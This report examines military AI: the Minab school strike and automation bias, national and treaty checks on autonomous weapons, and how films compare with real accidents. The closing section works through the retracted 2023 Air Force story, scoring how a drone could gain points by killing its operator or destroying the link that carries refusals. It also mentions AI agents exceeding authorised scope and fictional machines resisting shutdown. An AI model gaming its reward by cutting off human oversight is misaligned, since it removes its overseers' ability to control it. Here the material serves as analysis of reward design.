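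Former military officials told the news site Semafor that humans, not AI, were to blame because people had supplied the old data. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, also thought the strike used coordinates that someone had provided, though he had no inside knowledge. They are probably right about where the error began. But if officers stopped checking old data because they thought the software would do it, the human error was itself a result of trusting AI too much.

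More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon in March whether a person had verified the target. The Pentagon hasn't answered publicly. A "yes" wouldn't reveal much, since a reviewer could have seen the target listed as a Revolutionary Guard facility and approved it in good faith.

Officials say the inquiry into the Iran school strike has been all but complete for months, while the Pentagon says it is continuing. Hegseth's advisers planned to hold the report back until after the November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. On 22 November, 72news.ru, a Russian site relaying The Atlantic, reported that the Pentagon had still not given the causes of the strike. A provision in the House defence bill would require the Pentagon to hand over the report within 30 days of completing it, but the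 deadline would not start while the inquiry remained open.

A UN-backed fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, both at Minab and in a second strike that killed 22 people in Lamerd, Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports. The finding isn't binding, and "reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a court would need to convict.

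### What a reviewer needs besides minutes

Extra time by itself would probably not have saved the school. A reviewer who spent an hour rather than 14 minutes on the same database entry and outdated picture would have become more confident that it was a military base. She needed information from somewhere else, such as a new image, a public map or the school's website. A second source is useful only if it can be right when the first one is wrong, and the two Patriot radars in 2003 did not meet that condition.

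Coco gives several reasons why people fail to look for a second source, including the machine's past reliability, having only a small part in the decision, and having other tasks at the same time. A job that consists of pressing "approve" 50 times a day therefore encourages the habit it is supposed to guard against. One remedy, as with an air defence console, is to ask the reviewer for her own answer before showing her the software's.

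Several targeting experts told Bloomberg that software could automatically compare targets with public sites such as Google Maps and flag anomalies for a person to examine. Since the strike, Palantir has reportedly built tools that recheck the underlying intelligence for anything that would rule a target out. Refusing such tools because AI was involved at Minab would be a mistake, since a program can compare 1,000 addresses with a map in seconds and without fatigue. But staff need to know exactly what each tool checks, or they may assume it catches every outdated entry, as some reportedly did with Maven.

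A reviewer also needs the authority to refuse a target. The analyst in 2019 had some of the right information, but the note never reached the people choosing targets. Central Command also had a team for reducing harm to civilians. Focus, a Ukrainian news outlet relaying Bloomberg, reports that the Pentagon cut such teams by about 90% and that Central Command's went from ten people to one. Nobody from the team reviewed the Minab site. If ten people had divided 1,000 targets in a 12-hour shift, they would have had about seven minutes for each, while one person would have had 43 seconds.

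Finally, reviewers have to be able to refuse targets without hurting their careers. The administration wanted an overwhelming attack on the first day of the Iran war. An officer who held back 50 targets would have slowed it down, and if she was right, nobody would have seen the deaths she prevented. Hegseth's September memorandum on counter-drone equipment has a similar imbalance, because it makes officials sign an explanation when they refuse a request but not when they grant one. If commanders applied that rule to targets, reviewers would learn to approve them. Asking for a sentence of explanation for either decision would be fairer, though it would use some of the 14 minutes.

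An army can test how well its reviewers catch errors by slipping 20 targets that it knows to be wrong into a practice list of 1,000 and counting how many they reject. If they reject four, approval stops only a fifth of the errors. Airport security services similarly test screeners with fake images of weapons. The test also fits the advice of CNA (2018), a research organisation, which recommended that international talks on autonomous weapons focus less on whether humans are in control and more on whether forces avoid attacking the wrong people. The Pentagon could run the test on the staff who use Maven without waiting for the Minab report.

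### "My decision and my responsibility"

The main objection to relying on human approval is that people also misidentify targets, often without any software involved. By one estimate, human misidentification caused nearly half of civilian casualties in the war in Afghanistan. That share doesn't show how often soldiers were wrong, because it leaves out the times they identified people correctly, and it doesn't show a machine would have done better.

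Ramos, the former Ranger whose men shot two of their own side in 2009, had been fighting for 20 hours when he made his mistake. He still wants people to make these decisions, because they can infer what someone intends. A soldier judging whether a child crouching by a road is playing or planting a bomb can consider the time of day, the other people in the street and how the child reacts to being watched. Software, in his view, only compares pixels with patterns it has learned.

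Others, such as the former Google chief Eric Schmidt, expect more data and computing power to close such gaps, but Ramos thinks some of the limits are permanent. Trials could help settle this by comparing soldiers, including exhausted ones, with software on the same scenes of a crowded street. In Ramos's own case, he had context, experience and several sources that seemed independent, yet human judgment still failed. He accepts that software that flagged contradictions might have helped. His case is better evidence for giving a platoon leader such software than for keeping software out of the decision.

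Some objections to autonomous weapons don't depend on error rates. Shany (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, argues against them even if they follow the rules of war better than people do, because he thinks it is critically important to keep a human capacity to act. For example, a soldier may legally shoot an enemy conscript asleep in a trench, but might decide to take him prisoner instead. A weapon that perfectly followed the law would attack him unless somebody had programmed it not to. The same freedom lets soldiers break the law, and some have killed prisoners out of revenge. Whether human discretion saves more people than it harms is partly a factual question, and nobody has good figures on it.

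*On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025) argues that a machine can take over a person's role without deciding anything in the human sense, and that this change in how wars are fought needs its own moral scrutiny. The paper is responding to the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller, who thinks critics wrongly imagine that a weapon "decides" to kill as a person does.

Ramos also told his commander, as soon as he heard what had happened, that the decision had been his. An army can ask an officer who does that what he saw, and can discipline, retrain or forgive him. At Minab, an analyst's note, an old database entry, a piece of software, a shrunken review team and an order to hurry all came between the mistake and the launch, so it's much harder to say whose decision it was. A commander could make this clearer next time by recording who last checked what each target building was, when, and from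 which source.

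## What checks exist in other countries and in international rules?

Britain publishes more about its checks on military AI than Israel, Ukraine, China or Russia do, but outsiders still can't see which weapons its officials have approved or refused. International rules mostly leave each country to judge its own weapons. UN talks on stricter rules ended on 21 November 2026 with an agreement to keep working for two more years.

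### Five countries, four questions

A national check is more likely to catch an unready weapon if a published rule sets out the steps, a named official can refuse to approve the weapon, the testers don't answer to the people who want it, and outsiders can verify the results.

| Country | Published rule | Who approves | Independent testing | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Yes, for all military AI | Depends on the risk rating | Unclear for individual weapons | The rule and a summary of progress |
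| Israel | None specific to autonomous weapons | Not public | Not public | Very little |
| Ukraine | None specific to autonomous weapons | Defence ministry clears models for service | Not public | Press reports and some wreckage |
| China | Diplomatic papers only | Not public | Not public | Very little |
| Russia | A 2022 policy, with few details public | Not public | Not public | Captured weapons |

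A country may have checks that it doesn't make public. The Pentagon also classifies its senior reviews, and a Chinese or Israeli general may have rejected weapons without outsiders knowing. But outsiders have no good reason to assume that these checks work.

### Britain's "must" and "should"

The British rule is *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (JSP 936), a Joint Service Publication that the UK Ministry of Defence issued in November 2024. It applies to every defence project that includes AI, from office software to weapons. It uses "must" for compulsory steps and "should" for recommended good practice.

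Some of the compulsory British steps are stricter than the American ones. If a system has several modes, the project team must assess how each mode affects people. An American service can avoid senior review by stating that it doesn't intend to use a drone's autonomous mode, but a British team would have to analyse that mode anyway. The team must also state where people are involved and who is accountable in each setting, and reassess this if the setting changes.

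Other steps are less binding. When a component carries a major risk, the team "should" record why it chose AI over existing technology and get agreement from more senior officials. *Implementing dependable AI in defence*, a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon, says that an ethical risk assessment determines the level of approval a project needs. This is sensible, because a drone that picks its own targets might need a minister's attention, unlike a program that sorts invoices. But the toolkit for making the assessment was not available to the public in 2025, according to the Centre for Military Ethics, which worked on a related tool with the ministry's scientists. Without it, outsiders can't work out how the ministry would rate a particular weapon.

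The cover note also describes the rule as "the aiming point or ideal end state", since many of the supporting tools don't exist yet. A team that can't comply should understand the risk and plan how to comply later. This flexibility is reasonable for research, which would otherwise stop. It is riskier for a weapon about to enter service, because the plan could remain unfinished while troops use the weapon.

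The rule is similarly loose about software that changes. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* warns that a system that tested well can fail six months later because the enemy adapts or the setting changes. JSP 936 requires teams to monitor performance "at an appropriate rate". That might mean every week for a drone in Ukraine, where jamming changes within months, and once a year for a radar on a quiet coast. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) criticises both the British guidance and the Pentagon's directive for not specifying how their principles apply to weapons that adapt, but sees promise in British proposals for audits, operator certification and outright prohibitions.

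To apply the rule, the ministry has appointed a senior officer for responsible AI in each of 17 organisations, including the Army, the Royal Navy and a state-owned steel company. Each officer signs a yearly statement that must be supported by auditable evidence. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), these officers make sure that their organisation has procedures and that someone passes serious risks upwards, but they don't test or certify anything. The ministry describes the whole effort as being at a "formative stage" and warns that poor assurance could mean using systems "too soon when they are still unsafe, or too late".

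Britain does not appear to have an equivalent of the American law that stops full production of a major weapon until operational tests are complete. The officials who accept the risk of a British weapon therefore work for the same ministry that wants it. They may still be strict, but the public can judge this only from a summary of the officers' statements. Drone Wars UK, a campaign group, called the ministry's claims about AI weapons "vague to the point of meaninglessness", according to Computer Weekly. This criticism is too harsh on the compulsory steps, which are fairly specific, but fair about what happens to an individual weapon.

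### "Out of the loop when required"

In late May 2026, the Financial Times' *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval* reported that ministers were re-examining whether people should always choose the targets. Al Carns, speaking as armed forces minister, said there must be a human in the loop, but Britain needed to be able to "take the human out of the loop when required" because its adversaries wouldn't care about having a human in the loop. He insisted this was consistent with existing policy.

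He may be right. The policy, from 2022, requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. Like the Pentagon's "appropriate levels of human judgment", the phrase doesn't require a person to approve each strike. In 2024 Britain told the UN that it had no fully autonomous weapons and didn't intend to develop any. But Britain defined such weapons as those without context-appropriate human involvement or outside human responsibility. A missile that searches an area and picks a ship to attack could fall outside that definition if a commander chose the area carefully. Carns said that some British missiles already fly forward, identify targets and strike them.

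The report therefore shows pressure to use more of the freedom the policy already allows, but doesn't establish that Britain has abandoned a ban. Jessica Dorsey, an international law specialist at Utrecht University, told the newspaper that removing people from targeting decisions could significantly strain the law on responsibility and civilian protection.

The UK Ministry of Defence has also sped up its adoption of AI. In June 2026 it announced Taskforce RAID (Rapid AI Delivery), with £100 million over four years. The taskforce works in sprints of six to nine months, and one of its four aims is to build swarms of uncrewed systems guided by AI. The ministry's *The Defence Investment Plan* (2026) says the taskforce has "permissions and operating freedoms" and reports directly to the head of the armed forces. Drone Wars UK's *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing*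 reports that ministers exempted it from standard financial and procedural controls. That doesn't necessarily exempt it from JSP 936. The investment plan also promises new policies on dependable and responsible AI, but the taskforce received its money and deadlines before those policies were in place.

Drone Wars UK also reports that the ministry replaced its AI ethics panel with an "AI Expert Advisory Group". The old panel included critics from universities and civil society and had met ten times by October 2025. It could not block a weapon, but it left a public record. The UK Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 24 May 2024* (2024), for example, show the Army and the agency that buys submarines explaining how they were putting JSP 936 into practice. If the new group publishes nothing similar, outsiders will lose one of their few ways to see how the rule works.

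### Four countries that publish less

Israel has decades of experience with the radar-hunting Harpy, so it may have well-developed procedures for testing weapons that select their own targets. It has not published a counterpart to the American directive or JSP 936. Israeli officials have told UN meetings that military lawyers review new weapons, but the reviews are secret. In its public statements about Lavender, the army has discussed how analysts check targets, but not who decides that software is reliable enough to use.

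Ukraine's defence ministry clears new drones for service through a procedure called codification, which it has sped up during the war. It doesn't routinely publish test results, so outsiders can't tell how closely it examines a drone's choice of targets. The Financial Times describes one Ukrainian drone, the Saker Scout, as able to find and strike 47 categories of equipment as well as infantry. CSIS found that Ukraine leaves decisions to attack to people, which is consistent with the Financial Times's description if Ukrainian commanders don't use all of the drone's capabilities.

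An accident in May 2026 shows how hard it is for outsiders to answer these questions. Two Ukrainian drones aimed at a Russian oil facility hit one in Latvia instead. Ukraine blamed Russian electronic interference. According to Western officials, one theory in the Latvian military was that jamming had confused the drones and their software had locked on to the wrong facility. If so, the interference and the software both contributed, and a test under jamming might have revealed the danger. But the drones could also have drifted off course without selecting a target.

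China's public documents are diplomatic papers rather than military procedures. In a 2022 paper for the UN talks, China proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and regulating the rest. An unacceptable weapon would be lethal, act without any human control throughout its mission, be impossible to stop once launched, have indiscriminate effects, and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. If a weapon must meet all five conditions to be banned, the ban would cover almost none. A drone that could be recalled would fall outside it even if the drone chose its targets badly. The paper describes what China was willing to prohibit, but not who in the Chinese military approves a new drone or how many trials it has to pass.

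Russian diplomats have told the UN that in 2022 their defence ministry adopted a policy on weapons that use AI, and Russia maintains that existing law is enough. The best outside evidence of what Russia does in practice is captured equipment such as the V2U drone, but investigators can't tell from wreckage who approved the drone or what tests it passed.

### Each country reviews its own weapons

All of these countries except Israel have accepted a legal duty to review new weapons under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that expanded the Geneva Conventions. When a country studies, develops, buys or adopts a new weapon, it must determine whether international law would prohibit the weapon's use in some or all circumstances. Israel and the United States haven't ratified the treaty, but the United States reviews weapons under its own policy.

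Article 36 applies early enough to prevent a mistake, because lawyers should begin their review while a weapon is still a design. If a country finds that using the weapon in a certain way would be illegal, it can't lawfully use it that way. In a serious review of Russia's V2U, lawyers would have had to ask whether its software could distinguish a military truck from a civilian one, and what would happen after launch if it couldn't.

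But the treaty doesn't create a body to check these reviews. Each country reviews itself and has no duty to publish the result or share it with other members. Only a minority of the treaty's more than 170 parties are publicly known to have a formal review procedure. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell whether a country had reviewed the V2U carefully or not at all.

As in American legal reviews, lawyers judge the weapon in its intended use and have no maximum error rate to apply. A weapon can therefore pass review and still be too unreliable for some settings.

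Software makes legal reviews harder to time, because an update can add targets or introduce mistakes after the lawyers have finished. Article 36 sets no threshold for reopening a review after such changes. A military could have lawyers review the drone's limits instead of each version, and require engineers to repeat a fixed set of trials before every release. If the drone failed any of them, the lawyers would have to review it again.

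### A promise to train people against automation bias

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy comes closer to addressing the problem of misplaced trust. The United States launched it in 2023, and more than 50 countries endorsed it, including Britain and Ukraine. Israel, China and Russia did not endorse it.

Under the declaration, countries should train the people who use or approve military AI to understand its limits and reduce the risk of automation bias. They should test systems rigorously throughout their working lives, have senior officials oversee weapons and other high-consequence uses, and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. If the US Army had followed these principles before 2003, Patriot crews would have learned to question a false missile symbol, and a senior official would have had to ask why automatic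 mode was the default.

None of this is legally binding, and the declaration has no inspectors, required reports or penalties. The training commitment has no measure of success. One army could show its recruits a half-hour slideshow about automation bias, while another could include wrong targets in exercises and count how many its crews rejected. Both could claim to have kept the commitment, but only the second would know whether its training worked.

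The declaration can still be useful, but its effect depends on people inside each country who already want to act on it. For example, an officer who wants a course on automation bias can point out that her government has promised one. Allies can also compare training methods without first agreeing on a treaty.

### What the Geneva talks produced

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. It has separate protocols for particular weapons, such as mines and incendiary weapons. A 1995 protocol banned blinding lasers before armies had used them widely, which shows that governments can prohibit a weapon early. But blinding lasers offered a modest military advantage, so countries gave up much less than they would by banning autonomous weapons.

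Before the November 2026 conference, government experts agreed on elements of a possible set of rules without deciding whether the rules would be binding, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). Drafts from 2024 and 2025 would have prohibited autonomous weapons that nobody could use in line with the law of war, for instance because users couldn't predict or limit their effects. For other autonomous weapons, the drafts called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", with limits on targets, duration and area, as well as for testing and training.

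Much of the draft text would allow weapons that already exist. A munition that hunts trucks and has no radio could probably satisfy the drafts if its crew set a short time limit and used it on a road with few civilians. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, wants stricter rules. It would ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and restrict the rest. Its recommendations include human supervision and the ability to intervene in time, which a weapon without a radio can't provide. The ICRC's rules would probably restrict the Harpy rather than ban it, because it attacks radars rather than people. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, would also ban weapons that target people or that humans can't meaningfully control.

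Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations on binding rules. Halfway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* reported that 98 countries supported a binding agreement, which would be about three-quarters of the convention's members if all 98 were parties to it. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which relays Reuters. Ukraine supported a protocol or was open to one, according to a Guardian report relayed by Shpodareva, even though it needs autonomous weapons more urgently than most countries. Press accounts don't list China among the main opponents, but that isn't evidence that it supported binding rules.

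The convention works by consensus, so one country can block a decision. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that several formal meetings were cancelled because of Russia's procedural objections. Delegates reached a compromise only after negotiating past 4 a.m. on 21 November. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegates had objected to the word "negotiate", so the conference agreed to "develop" an instrument instead. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) gives the word as "elaborate".

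The experts now have until 2028 to write the instrument, and they can also recommend whether it should be a binding protocol, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said the path to binding rules was still open. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate them. The agreement is a step forward because the experts' earlier task was to prepare elements, and their new one is to produce an instrument. But it doesn't restrict any weapon in the meantime, and any one country can still block the result in 2028.

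Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could pursue it outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where decisions require consensus. In October 2026, 163 countries backed a resolution in a UN General Assembly committee calling for negotiations on an instrument, and the General Assembly doesn't need consensus. Countries that wanted to ban landmines also went outside the convention in the 1990s, after talks under it had produced only partial limits. Their treaty led many armies to give up landmines, but the United States, Russia and China never joined. In 2025 Poland, Finland and the Baltic states decided to leave it because they feared Russia. Members of an autonomous weapons treaty could also come under pressure to leave if the main military powers didn't join.

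### Who could stop a drone next month?

Suppose a British team spends eight months building a swarm that selects its own targets, and the Army wants to send it to Estonia next month. None of the trials included a civilian vehicle. The official responsible for accepting the risk or a minister could refuse. A lawyer conducting the Article 36 review could advise that the evidence was too weak to show the swarm could be used lawfully. These people can stop a particular weapon because they act before troops receive it. But they work for the government that wants it, so the result depends on whether they have the test data and whether refusing would damage their careers.

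The Army's senior officer for responsible AI could warn about the swarm but couldn't certify it or declare it unfit. If a member of Parliament knew that the trials had left out civilian vehicles, she could quote the Political Declaration's commitment to rigorous testing. The Geneva mandate wouldn't give anyone grounds to stop the deployment.

Even under a binding treaty, inspectors would struggle to check a single decision to trust an autonomous weapon. They can count missiles, but two drones that look identical may run different software, and an engineer can change it in minutes. A treaty would work better if it required records that are hard to fabricate later, such as test results for each software version and logs of the targets the software selected. Governments would resist showing these records to rivals, because the records could reveal how to fool the weapon.

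International rules could still reduce the pressure governments feel to field autonomous weapons early. In the earlier example of two rival countries, fielding early was the better choice if a government thought the chance of its rival doing the same was above one in three. If credible rules lowered that estimate from 40% to 25%, finishing the tests would become the better choice. But governments would need some reason to believe that their rivals were following the rules, and the Geneva agreement doesn't yet oblige anyone to provide it.

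## How do films and novels compare with the record?

In *The Terminator* (1984), an American defence computer called Skynet decides that all people are a threat and starts a nuclear war to exterminate them. The documented accidents with automated weapons have more ordinary causes, such as a transponder that lost power or software that misclassified a descending jet as a missile. But some fiction is much closer to the record. In *RoboCop* (1987), an executive wants to sell a robot whether or not it works, and *WarGames* (1983) begins with officials replacing missile officers who hesitated to launch.

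People on both sides of the debate about autonomous weapons often assume that such films and novels frighten the public. The evidence for that is weak, although one film probably sped up an American policy on computer security.

### Eight stories and a real accident

The table compares eight works with the Patriot shootdowns of 2003. "Second Variety" is a short story by Philip K. Dick, and "The Ultimate Computer" is an episode of *Star Trek*. *Slaughterbots* is a short campaign film from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that warns about the dangers of AI.

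| Work | Who hands over control | What fails | Who notices | Missing check | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Second Variety" (1953) | An army lets factories redesign its robots | New models attack both sides | Soldiers under attack | Approval of new designs | Both armies, with more to come |
| *Dr. Strangelove* (1964) | The Soviet Union automates retaliation | A general's sanity and a bomber's radio | The general's aide | A second person to confirm the order | The world |
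| "The Ultimate Computer" (1968) | A fleet lets a computer run a starship | It fires at full power in an exercise | The captain | A working off switch | One crew and dozens of others |
| *WarGames* (1983) | Officials replace missile officers | A computer can't tell a game from a war | A teenager and the designer | People in the silos | Almost a nuclear war |
| *The Terminator* (1984) | The military lets a computer run its defences | It turns on everyone | Nobody in time | None shown | Most of humanity |
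| *RoboCop* (1987) | A company arms a robot for a sales demonstration | It misses that a man has dropped his gun | Everyone in the room | Unloaded guns | One man |
| *Stealth* (2005) | The US Navy adds a drone to a squadron | It ignores orders after a lightning strike | Its fellow pilots | Grounding it for tests | Radioactive fallout and several deaths |
| *Slaughterbots* (2017) | A company sells tiny killer drones | Nothing: they work | The public, afterwards | Limits on who can get them | Politicians and many students |
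| Patriot (2003) | The US Army, over many years | It mistakes friendly aircraft for missiles | Investigators, afterwards | Reliable information from a second source | Three airmen |

### A single day or eighteen years

In *Terminator 2* (1991), Skynet gains control after its maker's computers fly bombers with a perfect record. Congress funds Skynet as a larger system, which goes online on 4 August 1997 and removes people from decisions about strategic defence. By the end of the month it has become self-aware. When its operators panic and try to switch it off, it launches missiles at Russia.

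In Terminator 2, the US hands control of its strategic defense to Skynet on 4 August 1997. Real armed forces seldom hand over control on a single date. The US Army advised Patriot crews against automatic mode in 1984 and had made it the default by 2002, while also reducing their training. Someone watching for a single handover date would have missed this change.

The sequel does depict one realistic mistake. Officials took the bombers' record, which showed that the computers could fly, as evidence that they could also run the country's nuclear defences. Patriot's designers made a similar mistake when they applied engagement logic meant for the edge of space to crowded airspace.

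The opening of *WarGames* shows more realistically how a sensible-looking decision can go wrong. Two officers in a missile silo receive an order to launch without knowing it is a drill. One wants to reach somebody by phone before he helps kill millions of people, and refuses to turn his key. Officials find that 22% of the crews failed to launch, so they replace the officers with a computer.

Their test measured how many officers would disobey a genuine order, but not how many would obey a false one. The officer who reached for the phone was looking for a second source, which the Patriot crews of 2003 badly needed. If a force measures only how fast and obediently people act, the machine will tend to score better.

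The film's writers may have based this on a real conversation. In MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie ‘WarGames’ Inspired Ronald Reagan’s Cybersecurity*, the screenwriter Lawrence Lasker recalls having a drink with General James Hartinger, whom he met on a tour of NORAD, the command that watches for missile attacks on North America. Hartinger reportedly complained that the Defense Department was always trying to speed things up and get people out of the loop. He said there had been false alarms, and that he slept well knowing he was in charge. Lasker told the story decades later, so he may not have remembered the general's exact words.

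*Dr. Strangelove* is more accurate about why governments build such machines. In the film, the Soviet Union has a doomsday machine that will automatically destroy life on Earth if anyone attacks the country with nuclear weapons. The Soviet ambassador says his leaders feared the Americans were building one too. When the American president denies it, the ambassador says they read about it in the *New York Times*. Governments that field a weapon early are often acting on a similar guess about a rival.

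### Motives and mistakes

Skynet, the AI in the Terminator films, identifies its targets accurately and is dangerous because of its motives. In the best-documented accidents with real weapons, the weapons misidentified their targets. Viewers who worry about a machine's motives may not think to ask how well it can tell a bus from a truck.

Rebellion is only one plot in stories about killer robots. Carpenter (2013), a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts, argues in *Beyond Robopocalypticism* that these stories vary greatly, and asks why rebellion has become the image people use in politics.

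In *RoboCop*, an ordinary malfunction kills an executive named Kinney. During a boardroom demonstration, he points a pistol at a police robot called ED-209, which orders him to drop it. He does, but the robot doesn't detect that he has, and it shoots him. Of the eight works, this scene is the closest to the Tornado shootdown, because the robot applies a reasonable rule to false information.

In "Second Variety", American soldiers wear tabs that stop their own robots, called claws, from attacking them. The tabs do much the same job as the transponder that failed on the Tornado. But underground factories build the claws and keep improving the design without anyone's approval. The factories eventually make models that look like a wounded soldier or a small boy with a teddy bear, and these kill Americans as well as Russians.

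No army has a factory like the one in Dick's story, but software updates raise a milder version of the problem because they can introduce new faults without requiring another senior review. Dick was right to worry about changes that nobody checks, though people will make the changes and the results will look much less human.

*Stealth* has the least plausible fault. Lightning strikes a Navy drone, which then starts to disobey orders, although a damaged computer would be far more likely to crash. More plausibly, the Navy sends the drone on another mission before anyone properly understands what the lightning did. The drone bombs a store of nuclear warheads that the pilots had decided to spare because the fallout would harm people nearby. An air force could likewise fly a drone again before it understands the effects of a software update or a hard landing.

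In the film *Slaughterbots* the weapon works perfectly. A company presents a palm-sized drone that recognises a face and fires a small explosive charge into the victim's head. Unknown attackers then use swarms of these drones to murder politicians and student activists. Campaigners showed the film at the UN talks in Geneva in November 2017, and it makes a case for limiting who can get such weapons. But it has little to do with trusting them too early, since more testing would only have confirmed that they worked. It also makes the drones look harder to stop than they probably would be, since soldiers in Ukraine catch much larger ones with nets hung over roads.

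### The testers nobody films

Independent testers and lawyers hardly appear in these eight stories, and they never hold a weapon back before someone uses it. A tester who found that Skynet confused refugees with soldiers, and so delayed the programme by two years, would remove the danger that the film's plot depends on.

In films and novels, one clever person usually sees the danger at the last moment. In the record, somebody had often noticed it years earlier, but the people who could have acted ignored the warning or never received it. Hawley, the Army psychologist, warned about Patriot's automatic mode in 1992, and an intelligence analyst noted changes at the Minab school site in 2019. A force can address this problem by connecting separate databases and protecting its testing office's budget, rather than relying on someone in the control room to catch the danger in time.

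Some of the works do show how a good check operates. In *Dr. Strangelove*, a deranged American general sends bombers towards the Soviet Union under a plan that lets him order retaliation if an attack has cut off his superiors. His British aide, Mandrake, finds a radio playing ordinary music and realises that no attack has happened. The radio works as a second source because the general doesn't control it. Near the end of *WarGames*, NORAD's screens show Soviet missiles about to land. The computer's designer persuades the commander to hold fire, and staff then phone bases that should have been destroyed and find people alive there.

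*WarGames* also shows a safeguard creating a new danger, as the standby order for Patriot launchers did. NORAD's staff can't unplug the computer, because the machines in the silos would treat a shutdown as the destruction of NORAD by an enemy and launch their missiles. Somebody presumably added this feature so that a surprise attack couldn't prevent retaliation.

"The Ultimate Computer" comes closest to showing a proper test. A fleet installs a computer called M-5 on the *Enterprise* to see whether it can run a starship, and sends other ships to play the enemy. M-5 does very well in the first exercise. It then destroys an unmanned freighter that has nothing to do with the trial, and when the captain tries to disconnect it, M-5 protects itself with a force field. In the next exercise it fires at full power, killing everyone aboard one ship and dozens aboard another.

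The fleet was right to hold a trial before putting M-5 on every ship. But it cut the crew from hundreds to 20 before it had any results from the trial, gave M-5 weapons that could kill, and let the inventor, Dr. Daystrom, oversee his own machine. Daystrom made excuses for M-5 when it went wrong, which illustrates why American law bars contractors' employees from most roles in operational tests of major weapons.

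*RoboCop* is partly realistic about how weapons are bought and sold. After ED-209 kills Kinney, the head of the company complains mainly about the delay and the interest payments it will cause. The executive responsible calls the killing a glitch. He later says that he had a guaranteed military sale, with a renovation programme and spare parts for 25 years, and asks who cares whether it worked. The film exaggerates, because real companies usually lose business if their weapons keep failing. But the US Army did start buying the Sergeant York gun before its operational tests were finished.

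### How far the harm spreads

Skynet kills billions of people in the Terminator films, and ED-209 kills one man in a boardroom in RoboCop. The death tolls of the documented accidents fall between these extremes. Patriot missiles killed three people when they shot down friendly aircraft in 2003, and the USS Vincennes killed 290 when it shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

*Dr. Strangelove* and *WarGames* are realistic in scale because they are about nuclear weapons, and one mistaken launch could kill millions. Most autonomous weapons now in service carry a few kilograms of explosive, so a single one couldn't kill nearly as many people.

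Thousands of small drones can cause a lot of harm if they share a fault too rare for any single crew to notice. Films rarely show this. *Slaughterbots* does show that small weapons become dangerous in large numbers, but its victims die because someone chose them, not because the drones malfunctioned.

### Have real weapons turned on their operators?

An armed aircraft that attacks its human controllers has been "historically limited to the realm of science fiction", according to The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator Was a "Thought Experiment"* (2023). Journalists who cover military technology made this remark in passing, without a systematic search, and armed forces keep many accidents secret. But the remark fits the accidents that investigators have explained in public, which involved misidentified aircraft, bad data, mechanical faults and human error.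 All of these can be explained without supposing that a machine wanted to escape control.

Weapons have killed the people who fired them. In October 1944, the American submarine USS Tang sank after one of its own torpedoes ran in a circle and struck it. That was a malfunction rather than a rebellion, and the same would be true of a drone that lost track of its position and flew back to its launch crew, even if it had the most advanced software available.

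In 2026, AI agents in laboratories' cyber-security tests exceeded their authorised scope, but they were not weapons, and their actions did not follow the plot of a film.

Skynet is far-fetched, but software doesn't need feelings or self-awareness to work against an operator. In principle, it only needs a badly chosen goal and an operator who gets in the way, which is why a story from 2023 sounded so believable.

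### The drone that never killed its operator

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society summit in London. He described a simulated test in which a drone had to find and destroy anti-aircraft missile sites. The drone earned points for destroying sites, but a human operator could refuse an attack. Hamilton said the drone "killed the operator" because the operator was keeping it from its objective. He said that when trainers deducted points for killing the operator, the drone destroyed the communication tower that carried the operator's orders.

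The society published his remarks under the heading "Is Skynet here already?", according to Fear of Landing's *Be Nice to Your Drone* (2023), and the story spread quickly. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* reports that the society added a correction on 2 June. Hamilton now said he had misspoken, and that the "simulation" was a hypothetical thought experiment from outside the military. The Air Force also denied running any such simulation.

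Hamilton's retraction is much stronger evidence that nobody ran the test than a press officer's denial, because he was closely involved in the Air Force's AI testing and had told the story himself. The denial alone is open to doubt because, as The War Zone pointed out, Air Force headquarters might not know about an obscure test at one base.

His reasoning can still be checked with invented numbers. Suppose a drone in training earns 10 points for each site it destroys. It finds ten sites, and its operator forbids three of the attacks. Then:

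- Obeying the operator: 7 × 10 = 70 points
- Killing the operator first, then destroying every site: 10 × 10 = 100 points
- The same, with a 50-point penalty for killing the operator: 100 − 50 = 50 points
- Destroying the communication tower first, with no penalty for that: 100 points

Software that found the highest-scoring strategy would attack the tower, even without hostility toward anyone. Penalizing attacks on the tower as well is the obvious fix, but it would help only until the software found something else it could destroy to raise its score.

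A better fix would be to give points only for sites the operator has approved. If the drone destroyed the tower at the start, no approvals could reach it and it would score zero, so protecting the link would help its score. In effect, this rule moves the operator from on the loop to in the loop.

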